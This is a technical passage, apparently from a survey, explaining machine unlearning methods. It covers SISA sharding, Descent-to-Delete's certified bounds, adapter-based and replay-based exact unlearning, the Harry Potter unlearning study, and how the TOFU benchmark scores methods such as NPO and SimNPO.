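The savings shrink when requests arrive together. If a company with S shards handles K randomly placed requests in one batch, the expected share of the data that it has to retrain on is about

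1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, 20 requests lead to retraining on 64 percent of the data, and 60 requests lead to retraining on 95 percent. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found in experiments that sharding saved time only when the number of requests was less than three times the number of shards. They cite evidence that real requests affect only about one record in a million. A company that can predict who will ask for deletion can save more by putting those people's records in the same shards.

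SISA can also reduce accuracy. These results are for 20 shards with 50 slices each.

| Data | Deletions | Speed-up over retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| Photos of house numbers (SVHN) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| Photos of 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

ImageNet has about 1,280 photos of each kind of object, so each of 20 shards contains only about 64. Averaging the models' full predictions instead of counting votes recovered about four of the lost accuracy points. Starting from a model already trained on public data worked better. Bourtoule and colleagues tried this with ten shards on a set of photos in 100 categories, and sharding reduced how often the right answer was among the model's top five guesses by less than one percentage point. However, the guarantee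 then covers only the data added after the public data.

Mercuri and colleagues explain that SISA's sharding works with any kind of model, and its slicing works with any model that learns incrementally, as neural networks do. But SISA is difficult to use for language models because, with 20 shards, each model would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and the system would have to run all 20 models to produce each token of a reply.

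### What Descent-to-Delete guarantees

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) keeps a single model. After each deletion, it adjusts the model slightly, then adds random noise to hide any remaining influence of the deleted data. This is approximate unlearning with a proven bound, also called certified unlearning.

Write X for the model that the company publishes after unlearning, and Y for the model it would have published after retraining without the record. Both are random because of the noise. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

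Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ

Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so a feature found in 10 percent of retrained models could appear in at most 27.2 percent of unlearned ones, plus the small allowance δ. Ignoring δ, an inspector who initially thought the company equally likely to have retrained or unlearned could be at most about 73 percent sure of either after examining the model.

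The definition is adapted from differential privacy, a standard for limiting how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Bourtoule and colleagues rejected such guarantees for SISA because a bound on a record's influence still allows some influence, and they wanted none. But the noise offers a protection that SISA lacks. Neel and colleagues point to research showing that an attacker who sees a SISA system before and after a deletion may be able to work out whose record the company removed. With Descent-to-Delete, the models published before and after a deletion together satisfy differential privacy, with ε and δ doubled.

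### Why a few steps are enough

A model here is a list of d numbers, θ, and training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over n records. The proof relies on three properties of the loss on each record:

- Moving θ by a distance r changes the loss by at most Lr, so L limits how steep the loss can be.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, with a curvature of at least m.
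- The curvature is never more than M.

A bowl has one lowest point, which is the optimum. Logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier, can meet these conditions, at least with a small penalty on large weights.

The company trains the model by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves θ a short distance in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest, and saves the result privately. To delete a record, it removes the record from the dataset, starts from the saved model and takes a fixed number, I, of gradient descent steps on the remaining data. It then replaces the saved model with the new one. Whenever it publishes a model, it adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d numbers in θ and releases only the noisy copy.

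The saved model is a good starting point because deleting one record hardly moves the optimum. Let θ* be the optimum before the deletion, θ′ the optimum after it, and r the distance between them. The point θ′ is at least as good as θ* for the remaining records, so θ* can be better on the full dataset only because of the deleted record. That record's loss differs between the two points by at most Lr, and it makes up one nth of the average. The average loss on the full dataset is therefore at most Lr/n higher at θ′ than at θ*. But the loss is a bowl with its lowest point at θ*, so at a distance r it must be at least (m/2)r² higher. Together these give (m/2)r² ≤ Lr/n, and so

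r ≤ 2L/(mn)

Neel and colleagues call this the sensitivity lemma. If L and m are both 1 and there are 10,000 records, one deletion moves the optimum by at most 0.0002.

Gradient descent then closes most of this distance. With a step size of 2/(M + m), each step multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most

γ = (M − m)/(M + m)

If m is 1 and M is 3, γ is 0.5, so every step at least halves the distance.

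### Keeping the error bounded

A model that is slightly wrong after one deletion might drift further with each new one. Neel and colleagues prove by induction that it does not. They assume that the dataset never falls below half its original size, which doubles the bound on the optimum's movement to 4L/(mn). People may also add records, so the sequence of changes can be of any length. The claim is that after every change, the saved model is within a distance

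E = (4L/(mn)) · γ^I / (1 − γ^I)

of the current optimum. Suppose this is true before a deletion. The deletion moves the optimum by at most 4L/(mn), so the saved model is now at most E + 4L/(mn) away, which equals (4L/(mn))/(1 − γ^I). The I steps multiply this by γ^I, which gives E again. Initial training runs long enough to start within this limit, so the claim holds after every later change too.

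With the values above and five steps, γ^I is 1/32 and E is 0.0000129. A deletion can increase the distance to 0.000413, and five halvings bring it back to 0.0000129.

A fully retrained model would also be within E of the optimum, so the two models are at most 2E apart. The noise has to hide this gap, and Theorem 3.1 of the paper gives the amount needed:

σ = 4√2 · L · γ^I / ( mn (1 − γ^I) (√(log(1/δ) + ε) − √log(1/δ)) )

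Here log is the natural logarithm. The table shows the results for L = 1, m = 1, M = 3, n = 10,000, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Steps per deletion | Greatest distance from the optimum (E) | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each extra step roughly halves the noise, so the company can trade computing time for accuracy. For a small model with 100 weights and five steps per deletion, the noise raises the average loss by only about two millionths.

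The saving in time is more modest. If the permitted models lie within a distance of 10 of each other, the theorem requires 21 steps for training from scratch and five for a deletion. Descent-to-Delete is therefore about four times as fast as retraining in this example, but every step goes through all the remaining data, whereas SISA avoided most of it.

### Secret models and growing costs

The guarantee applies only to the noisy models that the company publishes. The company also keeps a noise-free model, and someone who stole it might learn more about the deleted record. Neel and colleagues call an unlearning method "perfect" if everything the company keeps also meets the guarantee. To meet this standard, the company discards the noise-free model and starts each deletion from the last published one, which requires extra steps to recover from the old noise. For a model with 100 weights and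 the values above, their formula gives 14 steps, and the number grows so slowly that 14 is still enough for the millionth deletion.

The Descent-to-Delete paper also distinguishes strong from weak unlearning. A method is strong if it can keep the same accuracy while the work per deletion grows at most logarithmically with the number of earlier changes, and weak if the work grows as a power of that number. An earlier method by Guo and others is weak because its error builds up with each deletion. Descent-to-Delete is strong with or without the secret copy, as long as the loss is strongly convex. If the loss is convex but nearly flat in places, the company can add a penalty on large weights to give it enough curvature. The penalty makes the model less accurate, and strong unlearning then requires the secret copy.

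A distributed variant combines the method with shards similar to SISA's. The company draws a random sample of its records, with repeats allowed, and splits it into parts. It trains a model on each part, averages the models' weights and adds noise to the average. When someone asks for a deletion, the company replaces every copy of that record with a randomly chosen remaining record and updates only the models trained on the affected parts. Because these parts are small, the same amount of computing allows more steps, which improves accuracy for models with many weights.

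According to *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), Descent-to-Delete still had the best known asymptotic rates for deleting large groups of records when the loss is convex, although a newer method, Langevin unlearning, was faster for single records. The paper also presents a version that stops when the size of the average loss's gradient falls below a threshold, so an outsider can certify the deletion by computing one gradient for each remaining record. Other work studies how well an unlearned model performs on new data. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) reviews this work, including limits on how many records a company can delete before performance suffers.

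### Why the proof fails for language models

The loss of a neural network has many valleys and curves downwards in some directions, so there is no positive m. If m is zero, the sensitivity lemma no longer limits how far the optimum can move, and γ equals 1, so a step need not bring the model any closer to it. Removing one record could also lead training into a different valley, with very different weights. A penalty on large weights could make m positive only if it outweighed the downward curvature everywhere, and a penalty that strong would probably ruin the model.

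The noise is also a greater problem for larger models, because its total size grows with the square root of the number of weights, d, and the rise in loss grows in proportion to d. At the σ for five steps, the total size of the noise would be about 0.0013 for 100 weights but 4 for a billion.

Several groups have tried to do without the bowl. Guo and others had used a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss to jump directly to an estimate of the new optimum. On a non-convex loss this jump can go the wrong way. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a correction from 2024 by Zhang and others, which changes the weights w* to

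w = w* − (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(w*)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss on the remaining data, H is the table of its curvatures, and I is now the identity matrix rather than a number of steps. Adding a large enough λ makes every curvature positive, so the jump goes downhill. But H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with seven billion weights it would contain about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers. Any practical version has to approximate it.

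Rewind-to-Delete, also from 2024, covers general non-convex losses, but *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) notes that it still assumes a smooth loss, as Descent-to-Delete does with M. This is a serious restriction because, as *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) points out, the required noise grows exponentially with the limit on curvature.

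### Noise without assumptions about the loss

Koloskova and colleagues developed a method that makes no assumptions about the loss. They first scale down the model's weights if their norm exceeds a limit, C₀. They then fine-tune the model on only the retain set. At each step, they cap the gradient's norm, pull the weights towards zero and add Gaussian noise.

The proof compares this run with a hypothetical run of the same procedure that starts from a model trained without the forget set. The limit keeps the two starting points at most 2C₀ apart. The cap on gradients restricts how much the gap can grow in each step, the pull towards zero shrinks it, and the noise masks the remaining difference. After enough steps, the two runs are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. The developer can then fine-tune on the retain set as usual to restore accuracy, since this doesn't use the deleted data.

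The experiments used very small networks, one with about 4,000 weights and one with about 20,000, and deleted a random tenth of the data with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The larger network classified small photos into ten categories. It reached 40 percent accuracy after 10 passes through the data with the method, compared with 18 when retrained from scratch. The advantage was smaller at 50 percent accuracy, which took 23 passes with the method and 30 with retraining.

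Accuracy fell to almost zero during the noisy stage and then recovered quickly. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the weights still held useful information from the original training. It is hard to see how much from the settings they report, because each step halved the inherited weights, which would leave about a billionth of their original size after the 30 noisy steps.

They also tested a larger network, most of which had trained only on public photos. That part could stay frozen, so they unlearned only the last few layers. With 100 categories, unlearning reached 60 percent accuracy in 32 passes, while retraining took 34. Training with differential privacy from the start, which makes unlearning unnecessary, never exceeded 20 percent accuracy, even with a much weaker guarantee (ε = 50). The noise it requires grows with the number of records that people may later delete.

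These results show that certified unlearning is possible for neural networks, but the saving is small in the most realistic test. Koloskova and colleagues say that the method gets harder to use as the number of weights grows. A language model with seven billion weights is 350,000 times the size of their 20,000-weight network.

### Exact unlearning with removable parts

For language models, exact unlearning has advanced further than certified unlearning, by confining the deletable data to parts of the model that a developer can remove. In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) designed one such system, S3T, to avoid the retraining that SISA requires after a deletion, since taking a product offline to retrain it is expensive.

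S3T freezes a pretrained model and gives its layers LoRA adapters, which are small, removable tables of weights. As in SISA, the developer divides the private data into shards and slices. The adapter in the top layer trains on slice 1. The developer then freezes it and trains the adapter in the next layer on slices 1 and 2, and so on down the model. If someone asks to delete a record from slice 3 of 5, the developer switches off the third, fourth and fifth adapters. The first two never trained on slice 3, so they can stay. The developer doesn't need to retrain anything, and stores only one model per sequence of slices instead of a checkpoint for every slice.

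A deletion in slice 1 switches off every adapter, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues train several copies with the slices in different orders. If deletions affect slices 1 and 3, a copy trained in the order 2, 4, 5, 1, 3 still has three working adapters. Rotating the order so that each slice comes first once gives the best possible protection, so five slices need only five copies, rather than one for each of the 120 possible orders. If some users are more likely to ask for deletion, the developer can put their data last in most copies. The researchers tested models with up to 13 billion weights.

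S3T's guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If the frozen model was pretrained on web text that included a person's record, switching off an adapter doesn't remove that record's influence. S3T is therefore useful to a hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its patients' notes, but not to the company that built the public model.

### Replaying the training run

Another way to unlearn exactly is to repeat part of the training. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) has the training software record every choice that affects the result, including the order of the examples, the random seeds and the size of each adjustment. After a deletion request, the software loads a checkpoint from before the deleted data was first used and replays the training from there. It replaces each deleted example with a dummy that doesn't affect the weights.

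X tested this on Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, after removing a random 5 percent of the examples from a logged training run. The replay matched, bit for bit, all 2,775,208,960 weights from a separate run that left out the same examples. It also worked for a version of Llama 3.2 with over a billion weights, after X deleted 400 of 4,000 examples.

Deletion by replay still takes a lot of computation. If k deleted examples first appear at random points in the training run, the replay has to start from the earliest, and on average it covers k/(k + 1) of the run. Deleting one example therefore means repeating half the run, and deleting nine means repeating 90 percent. The method also needs a log kept from the start of training, so it can't be used on models that companies have already trained without one. X guarantees identical results only with the same software on the same kind of hardware,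 and tested the method on a single graphics processor.

The experiment also shows that "the model trained without the data" can describe more than one model. X's replay leaves gaps where the deleted examples were, whereas ordinary retraining would close the gaps and regroup the remaining examples. When X tried both with a smaller Pythia model, the weights differed, even though neither version used the deleted data. Whether the weights are exactly right therefore depends on which training procedure the developer has promised to reproduce.

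Bourtoule and colleagues observe that training on different data can produce the same model, so the weights alone can't prove that data was deleted. Someone who wants proof has to check how the company carried out the deletion.

### Deleting a record and deleting a fact

All these guarantees compare the model with one retrained without the deleted records. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), uses the same standard for language models. A model that meets this standard perfectly can therefore keep any fact it could also learn from the remaining records, as in the programming textbook example.

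Suppose a man's old address appears in 60 records and he asks a company to delete one of them. Even after exact unlearning, the model can still give the address because it learned it from the other 59. Descent-to-Delete can offer a guarantee because a single record has very little effect on the model, which is also why it can't remove the address.

Deleting all 60 records would help, but the company would first have to find them, including any that give the address in different words. If the records were spread at random over 20 SISA shards, it would also have to retrain about 95 percent of the system. The model might still infer the address from other records, such as one that names the man's neighbours and their street.

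Some researchers therefore define unlearning by what the model reveals. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), the goal is that for any question x and any piece of forbidden knowledge k,

Pr[the reply to x reveals k] ≤ ε

while the model's general ability stays about the same. Here ε is a limit on the probability of a leak, not on the difference from a retrained model. After the deletion of one record, a model that still gives the man's address can meet the retraining standard perfectly and fail this one. A model that has learned to withhold the address can do the reverse.

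Koloskova and colleagues also distinguish removing data points from removing concepts, such as a language model's knowledge of Harry Potter, and their proofs cover only data points. Methods for removing concepts, such as gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, generally lack such a guarantee.

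## Forgetting Harry Potter and two hundred invented authors

Reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles repeat the names, spells and plots of the Harry Potter books, so a company that wants its model to forget the books can't easily list every training record to delete. Developers fine-tune the finished model until it stops producing the facts, then test what is left. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) did this with Llama 2 7B in *Who's Harry Potter?*. Training the model had taken Meta more than 184,000 processor-hours, while the unlearning took about half an hour on four graphics processors.

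### What would a model write if it had never read the books?

Eldan and Russinovich give two examples of how the obvious method of forgetting goes wrong. The method runs training in reverse, so that each step makes the actual next word of the books less likely. In the first example, Harry Potter walks up to someone and says "My name is". A model can work out the next word, "Harry", from the sentence itself, so penalising it would make the model worse at predicting how people introduce themselves. In the second, the model has to name Harry's two best friends. Making "Ron" less likely only makes "Hermione" the top choice.

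Each word therefore needs a plausible replacement, ideally the one a model would have predicted if it had not been trained on the books. Eldan and Russinovich call this the generic prediction and combine two methods to estimate it.

The first uses a "reinforced" copy of the model, which they trained further on the books and on artificial discussions of them. This copy brings up Ron and Hermione even when little in the prompt points to Harry Potter. A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a score before converting the scores into probabilities. If v_baseline is the list of scores from the original model and v_reinforced the list from the copy, the generic scores are

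v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline)

with α set to 5. A word whose score rose with the extra reading probably belongs to the books, and it loses five times the rise. Suppose that Harry goes back to class and sees someone, and that the extra reading raises the score of "Ron" from 10 to 12 but lowers that of "his" from 7 to 6.5. "Ron" falls to 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, while "his" stays at 7 and becomes the new prediction.

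The formula does little when the original model already gives its answer a probability close to 1, as it does when asked who Harry's best friends are, because the extra training then hardly changes the scores. On its own, the formula never stopped the model from answering that question.

The second method replaces names. GPT-4 read passages from the books, picked out expressions peculiar to them and suggested ordinary substitutes, which gave a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Harry became "Jon". The original model then read the renamed text and predicted each next word. It would normally predict "magic" after "Harry Potter studies", but after "Jon studies" it might predict "art", because Jon is unknown to it.

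Eldan and Russinovich replaced v_baseline in the formula with the predictions for the renamed text and took the highest-scoring word as the target. They then fine-tuned the original model to produce these targets when given the text with its original names, so that it would learn to continue as though those names had no particular meaning. In one training passage, Hermione clutches at Ron, Harry speaks, and the characters point their wands. The targets are "her" instead of "Ron", "Jack" instead of "Harry", and "gaze" instead of "wands".

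Replacing names can teach the model to contradict itself. If a passage says that Harry walks up and introduces himself, the model would be trained to give his name as "Jon". To prevent this, the researchers left a name's later appearances in a passage out of the training loss and made its substitute less likely.

### What the model still knew

Eldan and Russinovich tested the model with 300 prompts based on passages from the books. GPT-4 sorted the replies for a familiarity score, in which details unique to the books counted five times as much as general mentions of wizards. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22 percent to zero, while that of "the" rose from 9 to 57 percent. Scores on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

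When asked who Harry Potter is, the model replied that he is a British actor, writer and director. It named a talking cat and a dragon as his best friends. These replies don't reveal the plot, but they present invented facts confidently, and a user who didn't know the books would learn something false.

The model retained some knowledge of the books. It still included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools and knew "Mudblood", the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich considered such leaks to be knowledge available on Wikipedia, and they published the model so that others could look for more. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that questions in Russian easily got correct descriptions of Harry, Dumbledore and Snape from the model. An odd string of English words also produced a quotation from Dumbledore.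 The training text was in English, so it may have had little effect on the associations that Russian questions trigger. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) claims in its full title that removing Harry Potter "is harder than reported".

It is hard to say how much the model should have known, because Eldan and Russinovich did not have Llama 2's training data and nobody had a copy of the model trained without the books. Such a copy might well have learned about Hogwarts from other text and listed it among fictional schools.

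### Authors who never existed

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by making up the facts. Their benchmark, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote the biographies from assigned details such as a birthplace, a genre and the parents' jobs. Without these details, it had given most authors birth years in the 1970s and book titles full of "echoes", "whispers" and "tides".

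Because these authors are invented, they could not have appeared in any language model's earlier training data. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all 4,000 questions, after which its answers reproduced 98 percent of the wording of the reference answers, up from 36 percent. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data. They made the retrained model that unlearning should imitate by fine-tuning the original Llama on only the other authors. This takes little computing, whereas retraining Llama without Harry Potter would mean repeating all of Meta's training.

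The comparison is clean, but the task is easier than many real ones because each fact comes from a single source and the model learned it in a brief final round of training. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in one Wikipedia article, and they doubt that forgetting a president or a pop star is a meaningful goal.

### How the benchmark measures forgetting

One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The answer is historical fiction. The benchmark doesn't simply check whether the model says so, because a model can stop giving an answer and still find it more likely than the alternatives. It measures the probability of a reworded version of the right answer, ã, and of five false answers, â, such as one that says she writes romance. The truth ratio is

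R = average of P(â|q)^(1/|â|) over the five false answers ÷ P(ã|q)^(1/|ã|)

where q is the question and |a| is the number of fragments in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per fragment, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. If this is 0.6 for historical fiction and averages 0.3 for the false genres, R is 0.5. A model that had never heard of Montenegro might give both about 0.4, for an R of 1.

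Each question in the forget set yields one truth ratio for the unlearned model and one for the retrained model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two collections. At each possible truth ratio, the test computes the share of questions at or below that value for each model, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. Researchers usually treat a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A model can fail by retaining too much or by giving the true answer too low a probability.

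A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and a test with fewer questions is less likely to find one. With two authors there are 40 questions, and the gap has to reach about 0.3 before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20 authors there are 400 questions, and a gap of about 0.1 is enough. This is one reason methods look better when they have to forget fewer authors.

Model utility measures what the model has kept. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which are three scores on each of three sets of questions. The scores are the probability of the right answer, the overlap in wording, and a version of the truth ratio. The questions cover the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world.

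### One question and three ways to forget it

Most methods fine-tune the model to reduce a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The retain loss is usually −log π(y|x), averaged over the retain set, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Reducing this loss keeps the right answers likely. The number λ sets its weight relative to the forget loss. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the stored answer about Montenegro a probability of 0.8.

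**Gradient ascent** is training in reverse. Its forget loss is

L_forget = log π(y|x)

Training lowers the natural logarithm of the answer's probability, which is −0.22 at a probability of 0.8 and falls by another 2.3 every time the probability drops tenfold. The logarithm has no minimum, so training never settles. For a single fragment with probability p, the push on its score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is weak when p is high and strongest when the answer is practically gone. Training then keeps changing the weights for no benefit. It also lowers the probability of ordinary words in the answer, such as "writes" and "genre", which the model needs for every other author.

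Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. Forget quality rises briefly and then drops, utility falls to zero, and the model produces gibberish. Adding the retain loss, a combination known as gradient difference, delays the collapse but does not reliably prevent it. In the TOFU study, a model trained with a similar combination answered a question about another author with half a sentence followed by "running running running". A developer could stop training before the collapse, but the right moment to stop varies.

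**IDK tuning** replaces the answer with a reply such as "I do not know the answer", which Maini and colleagues chose from 100 versions. The forget loss is

L_forget = −log π(y_idk|x)

This loss reaches zero when the model is certain to give the new reply, so training can settle. Asked about Montenegro, the model replies that it doesn't know. But the loss makes the stored answer, "historical fiction", less likely only indirectly, because the new reply takes up most of the probability. False genres become less likely in the same way, so the truth ratio may hardly change.

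Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, exposed this weakness by starting the model's reply with "The answer is:". This prevented the usual "I don't know" and drew out much of the supposedly forgotten information, which the training had hidden rather than removed. The "I don't know" replies can also spread to unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues found that IDK-tuned models gave them in response to common-sense questions.

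**Negative preference optimisation**, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' remedy for the collapse. It adapts DPO, which trains on a preferred and a rejected reply, by keeping only the rejected one. The stored answer takes that role. With π₀ as the probability before unlearning, the forget loss is

L_forget = (2/β) log( 1 + (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^β )

As π falls towards zero, the loss approaches zero and stops there. Its gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by

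W = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

At the start, π equals π₀ and W is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, π^β shrinks while π₀^β stays the same, so W falls toward 0. The table shows this for the answer about Montenegro, with β set to 1.

| Probability of the stored answer | Gradient ascent loss | Weight on gradient | NPO loss | Weight on gradient (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
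| 0.8 | −0.22 | 1 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.08 | −2.53 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.008 | −4.83 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a smaller β the weight fades more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple classifier's weights move away from their starting point linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

After NPO with a retain loss, the model would probably answer with a fluent sentence that names the wrong genre. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in their samples and count it as a success because a retrained model would also have to guess. A confident false answer is therefore better than "I don't know" by the standard of retraining, but a user who wants to find out what the model knows would prefer "I don't know".

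### Scores that rose quickly

None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried in January 2024 reached a forget quality of 0.05 without ruining the model. Even with only two authors to forget, Llama 2 never got above 0.01. Three months later, NPO with a retain loss was the only method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison to pass 0.05 for 20 authors while keeping most of the model's utility. After they adjusted the weight on the retain loss, the method passed even when the forget set held 90 percent of the authors. A moderate retain loss improved forgetting as well as utility, perhaps because it preserved the form of an answer while NPO removed the content. By June, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors, out of a maximum of 1.

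*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, October 2024) introduced SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, and compared it with the older methods on ten authors, using Llama 2 7B. The last column shows how much the model's wording overlaps with the right answers about the authors it should have remembered.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Answers about retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
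| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| IDK tuning | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

SimNPO almost matches retraining in the first two columns, but the last column shows that the model's answers about the remaining authors lost nearly half their overlap with the right ones. Most of this loss doesn't show up in model utility because the model also gave slightly higher probabilities to right answers about real authors and the world, which offset it.

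SimNPO corrects a flaw in NPO, which compares the probability the model gives each answer with the probability it gave before unlearning. NPO therefore treats a fall from 0.8 to 0.08 the same as one from 0.01 to 0.001, although the model barely knew the second answer and hardly needed to forget it. Fan and colleagues call this reference model bias. They also found that NPO did worse on short answers, with a forget quality of 0.58 for the shorter half of the forget set and 0.81 for the longer half.

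Their loss drops the comparison and averages over the |y| fragments of the answer instead:

L_forget = −(2/β) log σ( −(β/|y|) log π(y|x) )

The gradient weight now depends on the answer's length and how likely the model still is to give it, so short, well-remembered answers get the largest weight from the start. The formula can also include a margin that requires stricter forgetting, but Fan and colleagues usually left it out because it can speed up the loss of utility.

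SimNPO worked less well on real text. In the news part of the MUSE benchmark, the model's score on questions about the forget set fell from 62.9 to 44.8, while a model retrained without that set scored 33.3. Its score on questions about news it should have remembered also fell, from 54.3 to 39.7.

### Where the benchmark stands

TOFU is still widely used, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for language models. Forget quality alone no longer decides which method is best. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, using the same software and 27 rounds of tuning for each. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. The forgetting score is higher when less of the knowledge remains, the privacy score uses membership inference to compare the model with a retrained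 one, and the utility score includes the fluency of the replies.

| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| IDK tuning | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

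A model retrained without the invented authors scores 0.31, which is the target for forgetting. IDK tuning reached only 0.08, which confirms that most of the knowledge was still there. NPO and gradient difference overshot the target, making the answers so unlikely that membership inference could identify them. SimNPO came closest to the retrained model.

NPO may have done worse than it did earlier partly because of when training stopped. Zhang and colleagues had plotted each method at its peak forget quality, which can be found only by comparison with a retrained model. Dorna and colleagues did not use a retrained model to tune the methods, because a real developer would not have one. They also warn that combining the scores in a different way gives a very different ranking.

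They tested the measures on 30 models that had learned the authors' facts and 30 that had not. The truth ratio separated the two groups best, scoring 0.95 where 0.5 is chance. But it often gave clean results for models that recovered the facts after a little further training. The most reliable measure overall was extraction strength, which reflects how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest word for word.

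### Training a model on its own answers

Scholten and colleagues object to all methods that train against the stored answer, because these methods keep feeding the model the information it is meant to forget. Their alternative is Partial Model Collapse. When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, rare answers gradually disappear until little variety is left. This is normally a fault, but they cause it deliberately for the questions in the forget set while training normally on the retain set.

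For each question, the model writes several answers. The software gives each answer a reward, r, equal to 1 minus its overlap in wording with the model's original answer. It then chooses one answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/τ), and the model trains on it. The cycle repeats with new answers. Suppose one answer about Montenegro repeats the original sentence, one changes only the genre to romance, and one says "Details are not available". Their rewards are 0, 0.2 and 1. If τ is 0.25, the software chooses the last answer 94 percent of the time.

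The private answer is never a fixed training target, but it still affects training because the original answer used for comparison usually contains the fact. The reward also favours different wording over a different fact. That may be why the models ended up replying with inventions, gibberish, or statements such as "There is no public information", which the researchers had not asked for.

Scholten and colleagues tried 100 settings for each method on the hardest TOFU task, with models of up to 12 billion weights. Partial Model Collapse balanced forgetting and utility better than gradient ascent, IDK tuning, NPO or SimNPO. It also leaked less when they sampled 100 answers to each question or started the reply for the model.

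Their tests revealed two side effects of NPO. When they turned 84 questions about forgotten authors into multiple-choice questions, the NPO model often gave the right answer the lowest probability, so an attacker could recover the fact by picking the least likely option. NPO also made words from the forget set less likely in unrelated Wikipedia text, by 0.12 on average. A model that has to forget that John Doe is a carpenter should still be able to write "carpenter" in a sentence about furniture. Partial Model Collapse showed neither effect.

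The method takes somewhat more computing because the model must write new answers in every round. It has no formal guarantee for real language models, and Scholten and colleagues did not test it against further training. Dorna and colleagues did not rank it, and Scholten and colleagues did not compare it with RMU, so the two studies do not show which method is best. Researchers have since used these techniques for other purposes. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) covers SimNPO in a study of unlearning scientific claims, and *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) discusses NPO and Partial Model Collapse in work on preventing models from inventing software packages.

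### When the user supplies the forgotten fact

After a company removes a person's details from its model, that person may still paste them into a prompt and ask for help with a letter. A model retrained without those details could easily help, since it only has to read the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) found that unlearned models often can't.

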